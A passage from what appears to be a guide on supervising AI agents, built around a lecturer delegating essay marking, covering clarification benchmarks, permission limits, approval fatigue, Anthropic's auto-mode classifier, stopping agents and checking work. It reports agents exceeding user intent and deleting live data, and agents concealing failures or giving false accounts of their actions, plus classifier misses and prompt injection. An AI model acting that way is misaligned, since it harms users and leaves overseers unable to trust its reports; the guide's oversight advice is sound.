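| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked nearly every time and Qwen never did, so the user could learn nothing about the description from either model's behaviour. DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both counts, but with a neutral prompt it failed to ask in 44% of cases where details were missing.

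These models are now old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 419 programming tasks with known gaps and 80 without, allowing up to five questions per task. With a plain prompt that let it either ask or write the code, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the important questions. About 59% of the questions it did ask were on the benchmark's list of necessary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the plain prompt, but asked only 32% of the important questions. The models ran at low reasoning effort, which may understate their ability. The benchmark also counts any question not on its list as unnecessary, even if a real user would have welcomed it.

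A person can use the idea behind Fang and colleagues' own method without a computer. The method first generates many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or already answered. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results. This raised the share of important questions that GPT-5.5 asked from 15% to 37%, so it still missed most of them. Half of the questions it asked were now on the list.

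A supervisor can apply the same test when deciding how much detail to write. She thinks of two reasonable ways to fill a gap in the instruction and considers whether the results would differ in a way she cares about. It probably doesn't matter whether the feedback uses British or American spelling, but it does matter whether a penalty is five marks or ten.

Asking questions also works better when the agent reads the available material first. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with four questions as Qwen did with six. Reading first is good practice where the material is reliable, but it would not have revealed that the penalty page was outdated, so the lecturer still has to tell the agent which source to trust.

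All of these experiments use simulated users, who answer promptly and never change their minds. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary commissions. Its 100 tasks were built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client for any length of time, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks. In a separate run, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. Many of the errors therefore seem to have occurred after the agent had understood most of the request, although misunderstanding a single requirement could be enough to fail a task.

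Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, those that understood the client better also built more working software. This doesn't prove that better questions caused the success, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. In the records of the original jobs, about 69% of the requirements that real clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Even people paying thousands of dollars don't remember everything at the start, so a supervisor should expect to revise the brief after seeing some early work.

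### Planning with the agent

Another way to find gaps is to have the agent draft a plan and correct it before the work begins. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or setting an alarm, and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

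Editing clearly helped with one of the three flawed plans, the one for the currency task. That plan put two transactions into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. None of the people who were unable to edit the plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. On the other two flawed plans, editing either made no significant difference to the plan's quality or lowered it. Editing also did some damage to good plans. On the alarm task, for example, the success rate fell from about 92% to below 80%.

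Editing also did not help people judge which plans to trust. In every group, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time, largely because they trusted nearly every plan. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. One participant who could edit mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but added that a couple had needed more work.

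In this experiment, people who could edit the plans were less confident in them than people who couldn't, and found the work more demanding and frustrating. But they were no better at telling which plans to doubt, so their lower confidence did them little good. The misplaced trust seems to have come from how orderly the plans looked, whether or not people had edited them.

Even when trust in a plan is justified, it is a poor guide to the work that follows. The agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases (about a third) where it had a plan with the top quality rating. This is direct evidence against the developers' shortcut of judging the plan and assuming that the work had followed it.

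GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and current agents carry out plans far more reliably. The flaw in the currency plan was also a quirk of this agent, which participants had learned about from a short tutorial. The failure rates therefore probably don't apply to current agents, but people may well still tend to trust a tidy plan, since newer models write even more convincing ones.

The developers in the interviews had a better experience of joint planning, but they knew the subject. They often preferred one of several workable approaches and used the plan to tell the agent which one. Joint planning probably works best for telling the agent something only the person knows. It is less useful for finding errors in a well-written plan, and it gives false reassurance when people treat approving the plan as checking the work. The lecturer could guard against this by listing what the plan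 must include, such as the extensions and the current penalty, before she opens it.

### Limits in writing and limits in software

The lecturer can write "do not email students" in her brief, but the agent could still send email if it failed to follow that instruction. Leaving her email account disconnected prevents this even if the agent misreads the brief.

Developers can set both kinds of limit, through written instructions and the agent's built-in settings. Most of those who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on prompts, though one described an agent that sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. The manager who kept a list of things the agent must never delete would be well protected if the software blocked those deletions. If the list was only text for the agent to read, the agent might not follow it.

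Replit's software-building agent erased databases in 2025, which Dhanorkar and colleagues cite as an example of a large-scale production incident, meaning one that affects a live system instead of a test copy. An agent told in writing to leave a live database alone can still delete it unless its account lacks permission to do so.

Under the general principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. With the lecturer's own records login, the agent could do anything she can, including changing marks on her other courses. To mark the essays, it only needs to read them, the marking scheme and the submission times, and to write in one column.

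Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything, but it still carries risk. The essays may contain personal details, and some of the developers did not know what happened to data once it went to an outside company's model. The lecturer would need to settle that with her college before giving the agent any essays.

A test environment is a separate copy of the system in which mistakes have no outside effects. She could fill one with last year's essays and invented student names, then watch what the agent does. One developer used a sealed-off environment like this to learn how an agent behaved. The copy has to be properly separate, because students will get real notifications if the test version of the records system still sends them.

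Caps limit how far a mistake can spread. A prepaid card with $50 on it caps spending, and a supervisor can similarly cap the number of records an agent may change before it has to stop. If 23 of the 200 essays were late and the agent could mark only 20 at a time in random order, the outdated penalty would affect two or three students in the first batch instead of all 23.

Backups make some deletions reversible, if the agent can't delete the backup too and someone has tested restoring from it. Restoring an old copy also erases any good work done since. More precise ways of undoing an agent's steps are under development. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tested an interface designed to let people inspect and recover the state of an agent's task. The 37 participants felt more in control of recovery than when they supervised by conversation. Their confidence in their understanding exceeded their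 accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 26 for conversation, though the study treats this comparison as descriptive only.

Staged release means letting the results take effect a few at a time. A random first batch of 10 essays would include at least one of the 23 late ones about 71% of the time, and a batch of 20 would do so about 92% of the time. It is better to choose a first batch that includes some late essays and some with extensions. The lecturer still has to look at the penalties and notice that they are wrong.

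Supervisors can't always set these limits themselves. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and couldn't even choose which model it ran on. A college records system may offer only full access or none. The lecturer could then have the agent write the marks to a spreadsheet and copy them across herself. Limits in software can also have gaps. An agent without an email tool may still be able to send a message through a web browser where she has left her email open. Supervisors can check that a limit works by asking the agent to do the forbidden thing with a dummy record.

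### Matching the limit to the action

An agent's limits should depend on the action, because tight limits on everything would make it useless. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that could read and write files and send email from a test account. The students trusted it least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, rating their trust at 3.1 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask permission first at 4.65. They reacted less strongly when it checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers rated the stakes of that task higher. This may be because the agent only gave an answer, which the student could check before submitting anything.

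Students also disliked it when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". They suggest that the email bothered people because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else. Only one task involved sending something, so the study can't separate the two factors.

An action's reversibility and its reach both matter when choosing a limit. Reach means who feels the effects before the supervisor can step in. The table below sorts actions by both properties.

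| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the essays | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Students, if data leaks | Read-only access to one folder |
| Write draft feedback or marks | Easy | Lecturer only | Write access to the draft area, with earlier versions kept |
| Edit a marking scheme that colleagues share | Easy, once somebody notices | Everyone marking the course | Read-only access, with suggested changes in a separate file |
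| Delete old course files | Possible only with a working backup | Lecturer and colleagues | No permission to delete |
| Buy a software licence | Depends on the refund terms | An outside company and the budget | Spending cap, and approval of each purchase |
| Enter a final mark | Partial, and harder once the exam board has used it | Student and exam board | No agent access, and staged release by the lecturer |
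| Email a student | None | Student | Drafts only, with the lecturer sending them |

The table classifies single actions, but repeating an action can change its classification. The lecturer can easily reverse a change to one draft mark, but reversing 200 is easy only if she still has the old values. A cap on the number of changes would also work better than an approval prompt for each one, since she would soon be clicking through the prompts without reading them.

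### Two briefs for the 200 essays

A busy lecturer might reasonably write something like this:

> Please mark the 200 essays in the folder using the marking scheme. Apply the college's late penalty, write helpful feedback, enter the marks in the records system and email the students their results. Be fair and accurate, and ask me if anything is unclear.

A colleague who had taught at the college for years could work from this brief, but an agent has to look up the late penalty and may take it from the outdated page. Nobody can check whether the work is "helpful" or "fair and accurate" without first deciding what those terms mean. The brief also authorises all 200 emails before anybody has seen a mark.

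To do better, the lecturer first changes the access. She gives the agent a separate account that can read the essays, the marking scheme, the extensions list and the submission times. It can write only to a column of draft marks, which students can't see, and to a folder for feedback. She doesn't connect her email, and the account stops after 20 essays until she renews it. Then she writes the brief:

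> **Purpose:** These marks count towards the first-year result. The feedback should help each student write a better second essay.
>
> **Context:** Use the marking scheme in the course folder. The late penalty is five marks, taken off once, for any essay submitted after 5 p.m. on 6 November. Students on the extensions list have the later deadline shown there. Ignore the old page on the college website, which gives a different penalty.
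>
> **Acceptance criteria:** Each essay has a separate mark for each of the four headings in the scheme, and these add up to the total before any penalty. Feedback is 80 to 120 words long, names one strength and one thing to change, and points to a paragraph for each. I will read a sample against the essays and reject the batch if the feedback could have been about a different essay.
>
> **Do not change** the essays, the marking scheme, the extensions list, or anything in the records apart from the draft column. Do not contact students.
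>
> **Stop and ask** if a file is incomplete, if two documents give different rules, or if an essay answers a question that we did not set. Leave that essay unmarked and carry on with the others.
>
> **Return** a table with each essay's submission time, deadline, penalty, four marks and total. List any rule you applied that is not in this brief or the marking scheme. Start with the 20 essays in the folder called "first batch", then wait for my reply.

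This might take her 20 minutes longer to write, which is too long if she is marking one essay but worthwhile if she is marking 200. The system might not follow the instruction not to contact students, but it has no email connection with which to message them. She can sort the table by penalty and check every late essay in a few minutes. If she typed the wrong penalty, she can correct the draft column before any student sees a mark.

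The brief does much less to make the marks right. An agent could misjudge an argument and still meet every criterion she can check from the table. She still has to release the marks and send the emails, and if she releases all 200 without reading any, the draft column will only delay the mistakes.

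## Approving, watching and stopping an agent at work

Once the brief is written, the lecturer starts the agent on the first 20 essays. It then either asks her for permission or acts without asking. If something goes wrong, she has to notice it, understand what is happening and decide whether it matters, all while the agent keeps working. Then she has to step in and repair whatever has already changed.

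Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, whether it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over the roughly three months to January 2026. A supervisor can hardly react to a short turn before it ends, and few people will watch a long one throughout.

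### Knowing what is going on

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will probably happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the theory in 1995. The lecturer perceives a ten-mark penalty when she reads it in the draft column. She understands it when she recognises it as the old penalty, and can then foresee that every other late essay will lose five marks too many. Someone who didn't know the current penalty could read the same line without noticing the mistake.

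People who do a job themselves learn most of this as they go. A lecturer marking by hand knows by essay 60 which essays were late and what she did about them. If an agent has marked those 60, she has to find this out before she can safely change anything. Endsley and Esin Kiris, also in 1995, called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, meaning that people who have been watching automation are badly placed to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues link it to a shift from taking part in the work to passively processing information about it. The same person must still be alert enough to engage deeply when it matters. This differs from the slow loss of skill over months or years, because it can happen within a morning, even to a lecturer with 20 years' experience.

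More detail on the screen doesn't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent took, with summaries in between. A few well-chosen totals may work better. Suppose the lecturer knows that six of the first 20 essays were late and two of those students have extensions. She should see four penalties and 20 marks deducted. If the screen shows six penalties, the agent has ignored the extensions, and if it shows four penalties and 40 marks, the agent has used the old policy. She can spot these mistakes only if she worked out the expected totals beforehand.

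### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt makes the agent wait until the supervisor answers, so in principle she can take as long as she needs. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A developer could face dozens or hundreds of such requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

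People who get frequent harmless requests learn to say yes. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. Reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds and clicking "approve" takes one. Reading them all carefully would take her more than half an hour a day, and she would find a dangerous one about once every two working weeks, after approving hundreds that looked much like it. On all the other days, a colleague who clicks without reading would get the same result sooner.

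Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article on building auto mode put the figure at 93%, but the two figures may cover different users and periods, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because it mostly reflects how many requests deserve approval. In the example above, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous requests would still approve 99.9% of all requests. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, somebody has to check how each handles requests that should be refused. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that they approve individual requests reflexively. That may be right, but users may also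 reject more plans because a plan contains much more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

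This is the best available evidence of approval fatigue in agent users, though it has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by working faster. The company also published the results to justify a new default setting, which gives it an interest in manual approval looking bad.

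### Asking less often

Some users had already dealt with the volume of prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

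Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most approval decisions to a second AI system called a classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In the study with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Humans had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they refused only six that it let through.

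The classifier did less well in other tests. In an earlier evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

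The developer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file it reads. An attacker can keep looking for commands that the classifier misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But people mostly chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

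The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. A human supervisor could reduce the same risk by reading the action and its target before the reason for it. This only works if the prompt identifies the target properly. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt reading "Delete job abc123?" would not have helped the user much, because they needed to know who owned the job and how the agent had chosen it.

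How often an agent should stop for a check depends on how long the check takes and how long it would take to redo work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem and look for the timing that finishes a job soonest. If users confirm only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart, while confirming every step is tedious. In a preliminary study, eight people followed the same cycle of confirming the work so far, diagnosing an error, correcting it and having the agent redo the steps that depended on it.

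A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the trade-off. Suppose each step builds on the one before, so after an error the agent has to redo everything from that point. A check takes c minutes, redoing a step takes r minutes, each step has a small probability e of going wrong, and the supervisor checks every k steps. On average an error falls halfway between two checks, so the cost per step is about c/k + e × r × k/2. This is lowest when

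k = √(2c / (e × r))

If a check takes two minutes, redoing a step takes one minute and 1% of steps contain an error, the best interval between checks is 20 steps. Over a 200-step job, checks and repeated work take about 40 minutes, compared with 400 minutes for checking every step. If the error rate is 4%, the best interval is 10 steps. Errors also take longer to diagnose when there are more steps to search, which favours checking a little more often.

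The formula assumes that each check catches the error and that redoing the work repairs the damage. If an action can't be undone, a check is only useful beforehand. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An approval prompt before each one would appear about once every 125 actions, and a person could reasonably be expected to read prompts at that rate. However, the estimate comes from Claude classifying actions one at a time, which can miss what happens to the result later.

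### Interrupting instead of approving

In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, supervision becomes better targeted, and requiring approval for every action would add work without necessarily adding safety. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, leading its account with the remark that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". More than 90% of their turns still ran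 without interruption, and full auto-approval had doubled, which could also mean that people were growing complacent.

The change in approval habits could account for all of the rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that these rates don't change with experience. If auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of the total, and all sessions have about the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. This hypothetical example matches Anthropic's figures without anyone becoming better or worse at supervising.

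Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product asked for approval by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. People who reach 750 sessions also probably had better experiences with the tool than those who gave up on it.

Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many errors occurred in each group, how many the users caught in time, and how many interruptions were unnecessary. The study didn't measure any of these by level of experience. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. An interruption rate doesn't measure how well people do either.

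In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the other common reasons were unrelated to errors, such as already having enough help or wanting to do the next step by hand. So at most about half of the interruptions look like someone catching a problem. Claude classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check.

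Data on Anthropic's own employees come closest to measuring results. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks, again as judged by Claude, doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that fewer interventions can go with better work, presumably because the models and the product improved. It doesn't show that the remaining interventions were the right ones.

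Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Supervisors can then watch a little less closely, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A supervisor who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon because agents "succeed" at jobs of that length is therefore likely to be needed. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is an unusually favourable case because it is easy to test. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, a supervisor has less evidence for deciding whether to interrupt.

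### Supervising several agents

While one agent works alone, its supervisor can attend to another. The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich proposed an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

Number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If each agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, a supervisor can handle five agents, attending to four while the first one works. If each needs 10 minutes of attention, the supervisor can handle only three.

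This is an upper bound, because it assumes that each agent needs help exactly when the supervisor finishes with the last one. In practice, two or three will need her at once and then none will for a while. If the 20 and five minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random (exponentially distributed), an agent waits about six minutes on average before she gets to it. An average of 3.2 of the five agents are then working at any one time, instead of the four that perfect timing would allow.

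She also has to rebuild her situation awareness each time she switches agents. If she needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing and read what it has done since, the interaction time rises from five minutes to eight, and the formula gives three agents. The formula leaves no time for breaks, other work or a proper review of each finished job.

The largest error is probably in the neglect time. An agent can go wrong without asking for anything, so neglect time shouldn't be measured as the time until it asks. With the vague brief, the lecturer's agent would enter 23 wrong marks without asking a question. It could run all day if the lecturer waited for one, but it shouldn't run past the first late essay. Several agents can also go wrong at the same time. If five agents all read the same outdated page, the supervisor has five problems, and dealing with one doesn't stop the other four.

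Her attention also gets worse as she adds agents, because automation complacency is more common when people do several tasks at once. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *The supervision paradox*, found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Even if she calculates that she could supervise five agents, she would therefore do better to start with two and add another only if she still catches errors that she or a colleague has planted.

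### Fatigue

Employers may push in the other direction. An article in Harvard Business Review, excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), says some firms reward staff for building and overseeing teams of agents, for example by using the amount of text their AI systems process as a performance measure. It also says Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when assessing its engineers. Both measures go up when someone starts another agent, even if they have stopped reading what their agents produce.

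According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and linked intensive oversight of AI tools to an exhaustion it calls "AI brain fry". Participants quoted in Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* described a mental fog or "buzzing" feeling after long exchanges with the tools, along with headaches and slower decisions. Several had to leave their computers. The researchers associate this strain with more errors, decision fatigue and a greater wish to quit.

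Slower decisions would matter a great deal to someone with five agents waiting. But a survey can't easily show that supervising AI caused the exhaustion. People with too much work may already be more tired and also use more agents to get through it. The same study found that some ways of using AI can help reduce burnout, so what people use AI for probably matters more than how long they use it.

Checking seems to be a large part of the strain of supervising AI. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined measurement with an experiment on AI coding assistants. A reviewer credits them with isolating the effect of the interface, measuring the hidden burden of verification, and linking that burden to stress and fatigue. The interface's effect matters for supervisors because an employer can change an interface more easily than how quickly people tire.

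Software practitioners in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described putting extra effort into verifying, questioning and justifying AI output because they were accountable for it. One said that AI had not eased their mental load, because being able to do more made them feel they had to do more, and that they still had to read every result line by line. This is the opposite of approval fatigue, where people stop reading, but the two may well be connected because such close reading is hard to keep up.

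Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for work that runs too long for one person. They also suggest tracking review time. If review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise when the work gets more complex, the reviewer's attention may be fading. Supervisors could also plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as a signal for the reviewer to rest or swap, a technique already used on airport baggage screeners. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on research into other kinds of automation and don't test them on people who supervise agents. They also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge reviewers' performance.

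A modest version for the lecturer would be to check each batch of 20 on a different day, starting with the late essays. The paid testers were at their worst after 50 prompts, so it makes sense to make the most important decisions first.

### Stopping and putting things right

Typing "stop" into the conversation is the least dependable way to halt an agent, because the agent has to interpret the message and may not read it until it has finished its current step. A proper stop control works outside the agent, by ending the program or cutting off its access. It also has to be within the supervisor's reach. If the agent runs on the lecturer's office computer and she is at home with her phone, a stop button on the office screen won't help. Because she set up a separate account for the agent, she can disable that account from anywhere without locking herself out of the records system.

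Stopping an agent's current action may not be enough. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training runs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Without it, a person who noticed the processes shutting down and cancelled only that command would have left the deletions queued. Stopping an agent completely also requires cancelling its queued actions and scheduled jobs, and stopping any other agents it has started.

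Some systems pause or stop an agent automatically. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where a person can't respond, the program ends instead. This is a sensible precaution against an agent that keeps trying to get around a block, but it can't catch mistakes the classifier doesn't recognise.

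The supervisor should try any control once on a harmless task. For example, she can have the agent rename 50 copies of a file, press the stop button halfway through, and count how many more names change. If 20 more change, she knows not to rely on the button to stop a batch of emails.

Once the agent has stopped, the supervisor should find out what it did, without relying on its own account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or made up files to cover them. They also cite a 2025 report by the news site eWeek that Replit's agent gave a false account of one of its database deletions. Records the agent can't edit, such as the marks system's change history or the email account's sent folder, are better evidence. The supervisor should save a copy of the trace and the current state before repairing anything, because a repair can erase evidence of the damage.

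Suppose the lecturer had used the vague brief and noticed the wrong penalty when the agent had finished 120 of the 200 essays. If the late essays were evenly spread, about 14 of the 23 late students would already have received a wrong mark by email. She would sort the essays into three groups:

- **Finished:** the agent entered the mark and sent the email.
- **Half finished:** the agent entered the mark but stopped before sending the email, or the other way round.
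- **Not started:** the agent did nothing, and will do the wrong thing if she restarts it with the same brief.

The half-finished group may contain only one essay, but it is the easiest to get wrong. If she tells the agent to carry on from essay 121, the student who wrote essay 120 may never hear from the college, but if she tells it to repeat essay 120, that student may get two emails with different marks.

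She corrects the penalties for the finished essays and compares each new mark with the submission time and the extensions list. She should make the corrections by hand or check every line, since there are only about 14 and a second wrong email would be worse than the first. Restoring that morning's backup would be quicker, but it would also erase the correct marks.

She then gives each affected student the correct mark, a short explanation and the name of someone to contact if they have already acted on the wrong mark, for example by dropping the course. She also has to tell anyone who has copied the figures, such as a tutor or the exam board, because correcting the original record doesn't correct their copies. It is reasonable for her to check the marks first, but she shouldn't wait until the whole batch is finished, since a student might make a decision in the meantime.

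Only then does she correct the brief and restart the agent, beginning with a few of the late essays it got wrong before.

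## How people check finished work, and why they miss errors

The agent has marked the first 20 essays and stopped, and the lecturer can take as long as she likes to check the table of draft marks. In the experiments below, people missed roughly half of the errors or more, even though checking finished work ought to be easier than catching a mistake in progress, because nothing changes while they look. They were often confident about the work they wrongly accepted.

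A silent error is a mistake that sets off no warning and passes the checks already in place. Getting rid of one takes five steps:

1. Suspecting: thinking of something in particular that could be wrong.
2. Producing evidence: doing something whose outcome would show the error.
3. Reading the evidence: recognising what the outcome means.
4. Repairing the fault.
5. Checking again, to see that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

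Suppose the agent has applied the old late penalty of ten marks instead of the current five. To fix this, the lecturer has to think of checking the penalties, sort the table by that column, recognise that ten marks is wrong, correct the marks, and confirm that every late essay now loses five. If she doesn't think of checking the penalties, reading the feedback won't help her find the mistake.

### Where the chain breaks

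In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 programmers through most of these steps. The participants were aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python, and each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious fault, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent error, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. One person did nothing on their last task, which left 71 of the 72 silent-error cases.

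| Stage reached | Cases | Lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent error | 71 | |
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 |
| Checked a risk that came from the task's requirements | 40 | 25 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the error | 30 | 5 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 |

In two more cases, people repaired the error another way, at least once by reading the code. This brings the total to 28 repairs out of 71, or 39%.

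People made an extra check in nine cases out of ten, so laziness explains little of this. Most of the loss came from checks unrelated to what might be wrong. In 23 cases people only reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. If all 65 extra checks had been relevant, and people had then done as well on the later steps as they actually did, the number of repairs would have risen from 26 to about 42. If everyone had instead interpreted their evidence perfectly, it would have risen only to about 30.

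The study does not separately count the last step, checking the repair. But in four cases, people knew about the error and still handed over code containing it.

### A check that can't reveal the error

One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code wrongly treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. The table below shows three tests of that code, with invented amounts.

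| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled one of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The test with the cancelled charge cannot show whether the code handles refunds correctly, because correct and faulty code give the same total. It looks careful and checks something the task asked for, but running it ten times would not reveal the refund error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero.

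Before spending time on a check, a supervisor can ask what she would see if the work were right and what she would see if it had the error she fears. If the answers are the same, the check can't detect that error, however long it takes. For example, reading the lecturer's 20 paragraphs of feedback for tone can't reveal a wrong penalty.

Asking the agent to check its own work has a further weakness, because an agent that misread the requirement the first time may misread it again. One participant said they had mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that a program must still handle correctly). Dissanayake and colleagues think the value of this kind of delegation depends on whether the person understands what the agent tested and what remains untested.

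In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of the result, for example that a list is in order. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter about the same as chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

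These rates make a review less useful than it seems. Suppose 90% of an AI's assertions are correct. Reviewers with these rates would accept a set that is 93% correct, but they would also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions.

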